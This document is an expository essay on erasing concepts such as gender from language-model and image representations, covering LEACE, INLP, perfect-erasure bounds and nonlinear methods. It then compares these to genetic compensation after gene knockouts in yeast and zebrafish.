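Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell limit what a linear classifier with two possible outputs can leak by assuming that the representation is also guarded against thresholded classifiers. Suppose a hiring system computes a linear score from the erased representation, X', and answers yes or no. If the answers revealed an applicant's gender, the same threshold would be a linear classifier for gender, which the assumption forbids. The answers therefore cannot leak more than ε, the small amount of leakage allowed for the representation itself.

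The argument fails if the classifier has more than two classes. In the product-of-signs case, a linear classifier with four classes and the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) gives its highest score to the class for the quadrant that contains X'. A second linear classifier can then assign C = +1 to two of the quadrants and C = −1 to the others. Both steps use linear scores, but picking the highest of four scores is non-linear, and that is enough to recover C completely.

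They tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, each represented by a vector from the language model BERT. After they erased gender with RLACE, linear classifiers predicted it at most 2% better than the majority guess. Classifiers that distinguished between two professions leaked little about gender. But when they trained a classifier to assign labels that would reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it essentially perfectly. An ordinary profession classifier need not leak that much, since its labels aren't optimised to expose gender. Still, a language model's final layer has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, so a guarantee for classifiers with two labels offers it little protection.

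### Why a concept can return in later layers

Later layers can make a nonlinearly encoded concept linearly decodable again. If C = X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are each ±1, two MLP neurons are enough. One outputs X₁ + X₂ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −X₁ − X₂. Their outputs add up to 2 if C = +1 and to 0 if C = −1, so the next layer has a direction for C that the edited layer lacked. If the engineer edits only some tokens, attention heads can also restore the concept by copying it, or clues to it, from the unedited ones.

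Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, looked for such recovery in BERT. They used INLP to delete part of speech, such as noun or verb, after one layer, then trained new linear probes on each later layer. When BERT could see the word in question, the probes recovered most of the information after a deletion in any of the first seven layers, scoring only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below probes on the unedited model. After deletions in later layers, they scored 16.6 to 46.4 points below, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild the concept.

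The pattern reversed when a mask hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context. After part-of-speech information was deleted at the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1% accuracy, compared with about 32% for always guessing the most common part of speech. Elazar and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Later layers therefore often recover deleted information, but not always.

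INLP is also imprecise. When Belrose and colleagues repeated a related experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from a layer without fully hiding part of speech, while LEACE hid it by removing 17. The choice of method also changed which layer appeared to matter most. INLP did the most damage to BERT's word predictions at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also found INLP imprecise, because in two of three cases deleting random directions harmed the model more than INLP did. Some of the shortfall that Elazar and colleagues measured in later layers may therefore come from INLP removing information other than the target concept.

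### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a concept, the obvious response is to erase it at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. The procedure computes and applies the edits one layer at a time, starting with the first, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. Edits computed all at once on the original model would not account for these changes.

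They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families, using about four million tokens to compute the edits and about four million more for testing. In each layer, they edited the input just after the rescaling step. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

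| Model | No edit | Random deletion | LEACE scrubbing | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

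Random deletion barely changed the loss, while scrubbing more than doubled it for every model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. That seems right, but it can't explain the whole increase. Three of the Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context, so the edits probably also gave later layers inputs unlike any in training. A cruder linear method, which ignores correlations between activations, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24, so the size of the increase depends on the method as well as the concept.

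Erasing part of speech is also a severe test, since almost every word prediction depends on it. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on much narrower concepts. A higher loss doesn't show that part of speech is gone, because each edit only prevents linear classifiers from detecting it.

### Retraining after linear erasure

LEACE edits activations, so switching it off restores the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that an engineer can merge such edits into a model's weight matrices, leaving no separate step to switch off. Further training can then alter the edit along with the other weights.

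Even a fixed edit is guaranteed to erase the concept only from the activations for which the engineer computed it. In the example of two noisy copies, the edit subtracts the average of the two numbers. Suppose fine-tuning changes the earlier layers so that the second number carries −C instead of C. The average then no longer contains C, so subtracting it leaves the concept fully readable. The engineer would have to recompute the edit as training proceeds. Belrose and colleagues suggest building scrubbing into training, but leave open whether the network would then learn to encode the concept non-linearly.

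No published study appears to have linearly erased a concept from a language model's activations, retrained the whole model and measured how fast the concept came back. The nearest result for a language model comes from retraining only a final classifier. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies and measured how much more often a classifier recognised members of a profession when they were of one gender rather than the other. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.1%, but widened the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction.

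This is consistent with the theorem. The mean representations of men and women are equal over the whole dataset, but they can still differ among nurses alone, as Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues warned when they introduced INLP. A refitted classifier could exploit such differences, which could then affect the gap because it compares men and women within each profession. Choosing among many professions is also a multiclass decision, and such decisions can reveal a linearly guarded concept.

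In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) used LEACE to give every class the same average image in standard labelled image datasets, including CIFAR-10. People could still easily tell what the pictures showed. Quirke and Belrose then trained several kinds of image classifier from scratch on the linearly erased images and measured the area under each learning curve, which is larger if a network needs more examples to reach a low loss.

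Erasure slowed learning but did not prevent it. On a version of CIFAR-10 with standardised pixel values, the area rose by 19% for a simple MLP, 17% for a small convolutional network and 10% for an image transformer. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, it rose by 2%, which is within the variation between runs. Networks trained on erased images also ended with a somewhat higher loss, and making them wider did not remove the disadvantage.

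These networks were trained from scratch with the correct label for every image. The study therefore shows how hard it is to learn a linearly erased concept for the first time. A network that already had the concept might recover it much faster.

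## Erasure against every possible reader, and its price

LEACE stops only linear predictors, so it leaves the product-of-signs encoding, C = X₁X₂, fully readable. Perfect erasure is a stricter standard. It requires that the edited representation carry no information about the concept in any form:

I(X'; C) = 0

Erasure against every possible reader requires the edited representation X' to be statistically independent of the concept C. The distribution of X' must be the same for every value of C, whereas linear guardedness requires only the same mean.

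If an edit meets this standard, nothing that anyone computes from X' alone can recover C. This follows from the data processing inequality. Let Y be the result of any such computation. The chain rule splits the information that X' and Y jointly carry about C in two ways:

I(C; X') + I(C; Y | X') = I(C; Y) + I(C; X' | Y)

The second term on the left is zero, because Y is computed from X' and adds no information about C once X' is known. Information is never negative, so I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; X') = 0. The argument holds for a network of any size, linear or not, and for any amount of training. It requires that Y be computed from X' alone, so it doesn't apply to later layers that also receive unedited tokens.

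### The minimum price

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives how much of X can survive perfect erasure, under four main assumptions:

- The edit has access to X but not to C.
- X takes finitely many values.
- No representation occurs with more than one value of the concept, so X determines C.
- There are more possible representations than concept values.

The last assumption ensures that an edit can erase C perfectly and still keep some information about the input. Suppose one class contains a single word and the other contains two equally likely words. The edit can output 0 for the first word of the pair, 1 for the second, and the result of a fair coin toss for the single word. Both classes then produce 0 and 1 equally often, but the output still helps distinguish the two words in the pair.

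The upper limit comes from an identity that holds for any edit:

I(X'; X) = I(X'; C) + I(X'; X | C) − I(X'; C | X)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the edit uses only X, so X' tells someone who already has X nothing more about C. This leaves

I(X'; X) = I(X'; X | C) ≤ H(X | C)

H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. It equals H(X) − I(X; C), so perfect erasure removes at least I(X; C) bits of information about X, which is the amount X held about the concept. An edit removes only this minimum if X' and C together determine X.

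For example, suppose there are eight equally likely words, four male (king, father, uncle, actor) and four female (queen, mother, aunt, actress). Identifying a word takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Someone who knows the gender needs only log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so at most 2 of the 3 bits can survive the complete erasure of gender. One edit that reaches this limit outputs 1 for king and queen, 2 for father and mother, 3 for uncle and aunt, and 4 for actor and actress. Each output is equally likely to come from either gender, and the output and gender together identify the word.

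This pairing works because the two classes have the same number of words with the same probabilities. Such a match is necessary for reaching the bound only when an edit gives each representation one fixed output, though *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats it as necessary in general. The coin-tossing edit above reaches the bound with classes of unequal size. More generally, an edit can output the actual word together with a random draw from the other class, always listing the two classes in the same order. Both classes then produce the same distribution of outputs, and anyone who knows the class can recover the word. Under these assumptions, some edit therefore always reaches the bound.

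An edit that keeps more than H(X | C) bits about X must leak at least the excess about C. For the eight words, H(X | C) is 2 bits, so an edit that keeps 2.5 bits leaks at least 0.5 bits about gender. A crude edit that shows the original word five times out of six and nothing otherwise also keeps 2.5 bits, but it leaks 0.83 bits.

The bound counts bits regardless of what they mean. An edit that pairs king with mother and father with queen also keeps two bits, but a reader can no longer tell which words are royal.

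### Copies and correlations

Suppose the network stores ten exact copies of gender next to each word, so that X becomes (X, C, …, C). Someone who knows C knows all the copies too, so

H(X, C, …, C | C) = H(X | C)

In the example, erasure still loses only one of the 3 bits. Noisy copies can increase the loss slightly, because each one makes C easier to infer from the whole. But I(X; C) can never exceed H(C), so erasing a concept with two equally common values never requires losing more than one bit, however many neurons hold it. Copies can also make a successful edit harder to find.

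Erasure is destructive when other information is correlated with the concept. For example, among eight equally likely people, three of the four women are nurses and one is a surgeon, while three of the four men are surgeons and one is a nurse. An edit can hide gender and keep two bits by pairing each woman with a man. It can pair a female nurse with the male nurse and the female surgeon with a male surgeon, but the remaining two female nurses must then be paired with the remaining two male surgeons. From the pair alone, a classifier gets the profession right for the four people in matching pairs and for half of the others, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

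No other edit would do better, because a classifier that sees only X' must predict "nurse" equally often for women and for men, although the true rates are 75% and 25%. Its error rates for the two groups therefore add up to at least 50 percentage points, an average of at least 25. The edit still removes one bit of information, but that bit now includes some information the user needs.

A simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* shows the same effect in trained networks. Each synthetic example had three hidden numbers, and the experimenters varied how strongly the concept depended on the first. After erasure, a non-linear probe for the concept stayed near chance at every level of dependence, and the second and third numbers remained almost perfectly readable. The first became gradually harder to read as the concept depended on it more strongly.

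### Independence overall and within groups

Even when an edit makes X' independent of gender, X' can still help a reader infer gender if the reader has a second source of information. Suppose a reader learns that a certain person among the eight is a nurse, and X' narrows that person down to either a female nurse or a male surgeon. The person must be the woman. The reader can identify two of the three female nurses this way.

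*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such leak is unavoidable whenever the concept is correlated with the task. The proof covers a concept C and a task label W, such as profession, with two values each. If X' is independent of C overall, then no score computed from X' can both help predict W and be independent of C among people with the same W.

To see why, suppose a score is independent of gender among nurses and among surgeons. The distribution of scores for women is then a mixture of the nurses' and surgeons' distributions in proportions of 75 to 25, and for men the proportions are reversed. The two mixtures can be equal only if nurses and surgeons have the same distribution of scores, in which case the score is useless for predicting profession.

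Without the correlation, such a leak is avoidable but can still occur. For example, if X' = W·C, where W and C are signs, then X' alone reveals nothing about C, but X' and W together determine it.

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They measured leakage as the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance. An attacker who knows only the diagnosis can reach 0.886.

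After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before erasure, so the images' representations still revealed information beyond the diagnosis. An auditor might miss this by comparing 0.886 with 0.804, the score of the best attacker without access to the diagnosis.

Much of this leakage is non-linear information that LEACE is not designed to remove, so the figure overstates how much leakage the theorem makes unavoidable. A follow-up test isolated the linear part by fitting LEACE on the same representations the attacker used, so that LEACE's guarantee held exactly. A linear attacker given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. A variant of LEACE that erases the concept within each group lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483.

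In the main experiment, that variant also reduced task performance far less than LEACE did. A linear classifier's score for detecting pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with LEACE, but only to 0.865 with the variant. By design, however, the variant leaves the overall correlation between X' and the chest tube in place. When a task is correlated with the concept, no useful representation can have both kinds of independence, so an engineer has to choose which one to aim for.

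### How practical methods fare

Calculating mutual information requires the probability distribution of the activations, which is unknown for a real network. Practical methods therefore replace mutual information with a quantity that they can estimate from examples.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extends linear erasure with kernels. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors as their dot product after a fixed expansion into more features. For one common kernel, the expansion of (X₁, X₂) includes the product X₁X₂. The product-of-signs encoding is linear in that expanded space, so a linear method can delete it there.

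The team tried this on gender in GloVe word vectors and BERT representations. After ordinary linear erasure, a classifier with a kernel could still recover gender with more than 99% accuracy. Kernelized erasure stopped classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in an expanded space guards only against readers that are linear in that space. Any reader that finds a further non-linear pattern there can still recover the concept.

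Later methods try to make the whole distribution of X' the same for every class. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) projects the representations onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the classes' distributions match as closely as possible. Its measure of mismatch is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method works best after LEACE has equalised the means. The number of dimensions kept controls the trade-off between hiding the concept and preserving everything else.

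Akbari and colleagues introduce Obliviator, which trains a series of small networks to reduce a dependence measure called HSIC. HSIC adds up the squared correlations between smooth functions of X' and functions of C. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if X' and C are independent. Obliviator erases gradually, so the researchers could record how much of the concept and how much of the task remained after each round. Earlier non-linear methods left the concept readable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator reached approximately chance on the same datasets.

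*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* bases its conditional encoder-decoder on the bound. An encoder turns X into X', and a decoder is trained to reconstruct X from X' and C. Training also penalises dependence between X' and C. If training achieved both goals perfectly, X' and C would together determine X, and X' would retain H(X | C) bits, the most that perfect erasure allows.

All three newer methods have been tested on BERT representations of the short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5% of the time. The figures in the first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the rest come from the encoder-decoder study, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

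| Method | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM, an earlier non-linear method | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
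| Conditional encoder-decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Methods that leak roughly the same amount of gender information range from 51% to 74% in profession accuracy, so most of what the weaker methods destroyed did not have to be lost. Density matching, for example, keeps 50 or 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which discards far more than the single bit of information that erasing gender can require. On tweets labelled by dialect as a stand-in for race, it did worse than the earlier methods. Dialect could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment classification accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%, while KRaM reached 53.7% and 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections when a concept is encoded non-linearly.

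The accuracy lost to erasure also varies with the model. Obliviator, guided by profession labels, erased gender from the representations of the language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects dependencies a model has learned, not necessarily a link in the world. That is probably right for much of the loss, but gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, so every model must incur some loss.

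Akbari and colleagues also skewed the tweets so that 80% of the happy ones but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Erasing dialect then reduced sentiment accuracy more. They attribute the larger drop to biased estimates of dependence, but the correlation would make the drop larger even if the estimates were perfect, as it does for the nurses and surgeons.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran the broadest test. Their method trains a non-linear probe for the concept and moves each representation in a direction that reduces the probe's success. To spare other concepts, it uses only directions in which similar, unedited representations vary. It repeats this many times and periodically trains a new probe to find what remains. The strongest version, MANCE++, first equalises the class means with LEACE and removes the largest difference between the classes' covariances.

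The language experiments covered 39 combinations of 13 models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter the user). Avitan and colleagues allowed accuracy on a related concept, such as profession, to fall by at most 3 points. MANCE++ stayed within this limit in 37 of the 39 cases and reduced accuracy at predicting the erased concept to within half a point of chance in 32. Obliviator came that close to chance in 13 cases and LEACE in 5. For gender, the hardest of the three concepts, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of the 13 models when the limit was loosened to 5 points, and Obliviator on none.

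These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the stopping point for each case that scored best on the test data. The final probe is also a small neural network, much like the probes the method trains against. Avitan and colleagues state that their measurements do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

### From defeated probes to proof

The kernel experiments of 2022 showed that information about C can remain in X' even when a probe fails to predict C, so a probe's performance gives only a lower limit on how much information remains.

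Direct measures of dependence have a similar weakness. With a finite number of examples, there is always some sufficiently complicated function that produces an accidental correlation between X' and C, even if they are independent. As Akbari and colleagues explain, HSIC avoids this by favouring smooth functions, on the assumption that any real dependence is smooth. Suppose C is the product of fifty independent random signs in X'. Multiplying all fifty recovers C perfectly, but any forty-nine of them carry no information about it, so an ordinary probe or an HSIC estimate from a realistic sample would almost certainly find nothing. Trained networks are unlikely to store gender that way, but ruling it out requires knowing how the network works, and failed probes do not provide that knowledge.

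A mathematical guarantee can weaken on new data. He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the images used to compute the edit, but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images, depending on the model. When the concept's original signal is strong, the squared difference between the class means that remains on new data is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to compute the edit. Rare groups are therefore hard to protect. For example, only about 100 of the X-rays used to compute each edit showed a chest tube without a pneumothorax, while each representation had 768 dimensions.

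The edits derived in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* erased the concept and reached the bound on synthetic data with matching classes. For GloVe vectors and OpenAI text embeddings, however, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples. There, the edits leaked less than the methods they were compared with, but kept only about as much other information as earlier non-linear methods.

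Similarly, the theorem behind the encoder-decoder applies to a network with perfect reconstruction and true independence, but ordinary training on a finite sample ensures neither.

An engineer can prove that erasure has removed a concept when it is feasible to list every possible representation. A table of word vectors has one entry per word, so anyone with the word frequencies and gender labels can compute the exact mutual information, I(X'; C), between the erased vectors and gender. But an activation inside a language model depends on all the text before it, and no sample covers every text the model might receive.

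## What happens when a gene is knocked out

A biologist who deletes a gene can confirm that it is gone by sequencing the DNA, a check that nobody can yet make for a concept in a language model. Even when the gene is confirmed gone, the organism often functions much as it did before. In baker's yeast, only about 20% of protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory, according to the review *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017). Yeast survives the loss of any one of the others, although it may grow more slowly.

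When a gene is knocked out, something else often takes over its function. But some genes matter only in conditions that a laboratory does not provide, such as a shortage of a particular nutrient, so survival alone is not proof of compensation. A cell normally uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA, or mRNA (transcription), and then building a protein from that copy (translation). The protein usually carries out the gene's function. Compensation can start from the DNA, the mRNA or the protein, and its main forms differ in what triggers them and how quickly they act.

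| Mechanism | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| A duplicate gene that is already active | None | Immediate |
| Rerouting through a different pathway | A change in the cell's chemistry or signalling | Immediate, or as fast as the cell adjusts |
| Feedback | Absence of the protein | Within the organism's lifetime |
| Transcriptional adaptation | Decay of defective mRNA | Within the organism's lifetime, as early as the embryo |
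| Compensatory evolution | Selection of new mutations | Up to hundreds of generations |

### Duplicate genes and alternative pathways

The yeast genes RPL6A and RPL6B are duplicates that encode two versions of the same part of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins. The two versions are 94% identical. Yeast survives if it loses either gene alone but dies if it loses both. Biologists call such a pair synthetic lethal. As with the copied bit, losing both does far more damage than the two separate losses added together.

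Genes with dissimilar sequences can also compensate for each other's loss. If a cell can make a compound by two chemical routes that share no enzymes, it can still use one route after losing an enzyme on the other. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner called this distributed robustness, to distinguish it from the redundancy of duplicate genes. It resembles degeneracy, since the parts that take over have different structures and other functions. Genes on two such routes can also be synthetic lethal, so a lethal double deletion shows that two genes compensate for each other but not whether they are duplicates.

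Sometimes the backup becomes active only after the loss. In mice, the protein RPL22 normally inhibits the gene for a closely related protein, Rpl22l1. Mice without RPL22 therefore make more Rpl22l1, and El-Brolosy and Stainier report that protein production in these mice is normal. Anything that removes enough RPL22 should trigger this feedback, whether or not it damages the gene. But other cases of compensation occur only when the gene itself is damaged.

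### Why a knockout can do less harm than a knockdown

A knockout alters the DNA so that the gene no longer yields a working protein. A knockdown reduces the amount of working RNA or protein, usually without changing the gene and seldom to zero. For many genes, a knockout does less harm than a knockdown, even though it removes more of the working protein.

In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) compared knocking out a zebrafish gene with knocking it down. The gene, egfl7, is involved in forming blood vessels. To knock it out, they deleted four letters of its DNA, which changed how the rest of the sequence was read and introduced an early stop signal. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain haemorrhages. Otherwise their blood vessels looked normal, and they grew into fertile adults. To knock the gene down, the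 team injected embryos with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to a gene's mRNA and blocks its translation. This cut Egfl7 protein by about 80% and caused severe vessel defects.

Rossi and colleagues compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos to find out what protected the mutants. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly. It shares a functional region with Egfl7 and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Two related emilin genes were also more active in mutants, but none of the three became more active in knockdown embryos. Injecting emilin mRNA along with the morpholino prevented circulation defects in a significant proportion of embryos. Emilins therefore seem to provide at least part of the protection, though the researchers expect that other genes contribute.

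### Decaying mRNA as the trigger

The 20% of the protein that remained after the knockdown might have been enough to prevent a response to its absence, but two other experiments make that unlikely as a general explanation. Rossi and colleagues found that mutating another zebrafish gene, vegfaa, made its duplicate vegfab more active, whereas blocking the Vegfaa protein did not. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe the converse experiment in mouse cells with a mutated gene for β-actin, a structural protein. A related actin gene had become more active, and it stayed so after researchers restored β-actin. In both cases, the trigger must lie upstream of the protein.

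El Brolosy, Boezio and colleagues (2019) traced transcriptional adaptation to the damaged gene's mRNA. Cells destroy mRNA that contains a premature stop signal, and in several zebrafish and mouse genes the adaptation depended on this destruction. Mutants that made no mRNA from the damaged gene showed no adaptation and had more severe defects. *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019), an account published by the doctoral researchers' network PhDnet, describes the same pattern for egfl7. A zebrafish mutant that produced no defective egfl7 RNA did not compensate and had strong vessel defects. The more complete deletion did more harm because it also removed the trigger for compensation.

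How does decay in the outer part of the cell affect genes in the nucleus? El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, propose the following sequence:

1. The cell detects the defective mRNA during translation and breaks it into fragments.
2. A protein, ILF3, binds to some of the fragments, which enter the nucleus.
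3. There the fragments pair with matching RNA that the cell has transcribed from the opposite DNA strand of a related gene.
4. ILF3, now at that gene, recruits other proteins that increase its transcription.

The evidence comes mainly from mouse cells in which a mutation in the actin gene Actg1 raises the activity of its relative Actg2. Researchers disabled genes across the genome to find which ones this response needs. Without ILF3, Actg2 activity fell in the mutant cells but not in normal ones. The researchers also found a stretch of 75 letters in the Actg1 message that on its own could activate Actg2. Mutations in a 20-letter section that exactly matches Actg2 abolished the effect.

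The team then looked for the same response elsewhere by disrupting 84 genes in human cells with two methods, one that produces defective mRNA and one that prevents transcription. In 754 pairs of genes, disrupting the first gene raised the second's expression more when defective mRNA was present. But 2,559 pairs showed the opposite, so a difference between the two methods is weak evidence of the response in any one pair. All five candidates that the team checked individually responded.

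According to *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025), researchers still debate what exactly triggers the response, but losing UPF1, a protein essential for the main decay process, at least partly blocks it in zebrafish, worms, and mouse and human cells. The response can also depend on the stage of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) reports that it occurred in human cells that had just begun to develop into neurons but was absent from more mature neurons and the adult zebrafish brain.

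Transcriptional adaptation probably does not explain why yeast tolerates so many deletions. Marszałek, Babik and colleagues (2026), in *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation*, examined 282 wild yeast strains that had a truncating mutation in one of the two copies of various genes. The mRNA from damaged copies was scarce, as expected if the cells were destroying it. The intact copies and related genes were on average slightly less active than in other strains. The intact copies became more active only among the quarter of genes with the steadiest activity, and only by 2.7%. Losing one of two copies is a mild disturbance, so losing both might have a larger effect. But yeast lacks the proteins that are thought to carry the signal to the nucleus in animals. Standard laboratory deletions in yeast also remove the whole coding sequence, so there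 is no defective mRNA to decay.

### Side effects and incomplete knockouts

Many mismatches between knockouts and knockdowns have a simpler explanation, which is that the knockdown damages something other than its target. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024), a review of zebrafish research, concludes that this is often the cause, particularly with morpholinos. In *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster* (2024), Scanlan and Robin found that fruit flies lacking either of two genes were viable and fertile, and they attribute the defects in their knockdown flies to off-target effects or other artefacts.

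Researchers can test a knockdown for side effects by applying it to animals that already lack the target, because any harm it does to them must come from something else. Rossi and colleagues injected the egfl7 morpholino into the offspring of parents that each carried one damaged copy of the gene, then selected 32 embryos with vessel defects. A quarter of the offspring should be full mutants, so if the morpholino harmed mutants and non-mutants equally, about eight of the 32 would be mutants. Only three were. At half the dose, only one of 42 selected embryos was a mutant. Most of the damage at these doses therefore came from the loss of Egfl7. At two and four times the original dose, the morpholino activated p53, a stress-response gene whose activation is often a sign of side effects.

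A mutant may also be healthy because the knockout is incomplete. In *mRNA processing in mutant zebrafish lines generated by chemical and CRISPR-mediated mutagenesis*, Anderson, Mulligan and colleagues (2017) found mutants producing unexpected mRNAs that escaped destruction and might still encode a partly working protein. An incomplete knockout is unlikely for egfl7, because cells contained hardly any of the truncated protein and injecting the mutant mRNA did not rescue knockdown embryos.

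The most direct test for compensation is to remove the suspected backup. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports such a test for the zebrafish gene bag3. Knockdown of bag3 caused heart and muscle defects, but knockout did not, and in the knockout fish the related gene bag2 was much more active. The researchers then knocked down bag2. This had no visible effect on normal fish, but in bag3 mutants it produced severe heart and muscle defects like those of the original knockdown. Side effects of the bag2 morpholino cannot easily explain these defects, because such effects should have appeared in normal fish as well. The researchers could therefore remove the function once they had identified both genes.

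### Compensation through new mutations

A population can also recover by evolving. *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* (Szamecz, Boross and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers started with 187 yeast strains, each growing slowly because it lacked one gene. They split each strain into four populations, 748 in all, and transferred 0.5% of each culture to fresh medium every 48 hours for about 400 generations. They also grew 22 populations of normal yeast as controls, since any yeast might adapt to the culture conditions.

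Average fitness, measured as growth rate, rose by 5% in the controls and 23% in the deletion strains, many of which came close to normal growth. Szamecz and colleagues counted a strain as compensated if at least one of its four populations improved disproportionately compared with the controls. By this measure, 68% of the strains compensated within the experiment. Strains with worse initial defects were more likely to compensate.

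Duplicate genes contributed little to recovery. Strains whose missing gene had a duplicate were no more likely to recover than the rest. The team sequenced the genomes of 41 evolved populations and found only one clear case of recovery through a duplicate. All three evolved populations without RPL6B had gained extra copies of the chromosome region that contains its duplicate, RPL6A. Adding copies of RPL6A to the original deletion strain also improved its growth, but adding them to normal yeast did not.

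The experiment included only strains that grew slowly at first, so it left out any gene whose duplicate already compensated fully for its loss. The result therefore does not show that duplicates are unimportant for surviving a deletion.

Most of the recovered strains did not return to their original state. The team measured gene activity in several that had regained more than 75% of their lost fitness. Typically, only 10 to 30% of the genes whose activity had changed after the deletion had moved significantly back towards normal. Two populations that began with the same deletion shared, on average, only 5.3% of their mutated genes. Even so, the mutations tended to fall in genes with functions related to that of the missing gene. If the missing gene encoded part of a protein complex, mutations affected another part of the same complex ten times as often as expected by chance.

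### Predicting which mutations compensate

Such mutations might seem predictable from a map of how yeast genes interact. Researchers have built one from almost 18 million strains, each with two disabled genes. If the map shows that disabling gene B helps yeast that lacks gene A, evolution in strains without A should favour mutations that disable B.

Klim, Zielenkiewicz and colleagues tested this in *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact* (2021), using mutations from the Szamecz experiment and a similar one. The map covered 26 of the mutations that appeared to disable a gene. It classified one as beneficial, four as harmful and 21 as neutral, a result no better than for randomly chosen genes. Yet such mutations were so frequent that the researchers estimated about 70% of them were beneficial. They suggest that small changes in a strain's genes or surroundings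 alter which mutations help.

Some of the "neutral" mutations in this comparison may have been beneficial, because Klim and colleagues counted an effect only if it was more than three times the standard deviation of the double mutant's fitness. A smaller advantage could still spread over 400 generations.

In *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* (Klim, Zielenkiewicz and colleagues, 2021), the same group evolved strains that lacked one of two genes with unusually many interactions. They ran the cultures for about 200 generations, or 350 in strains with a raised mutation rate. Of eight mutations that probably disabled a gene, only one was beneficial according to the map. This is a weaker test because the numbers are small and the yeast grew in a different medium from the one used for the map. The group again found mutations in genes with related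 functions. Compensation therefore seems loosely related to gene function, but measurements of gene pairs do not predict which mutations will compensate.

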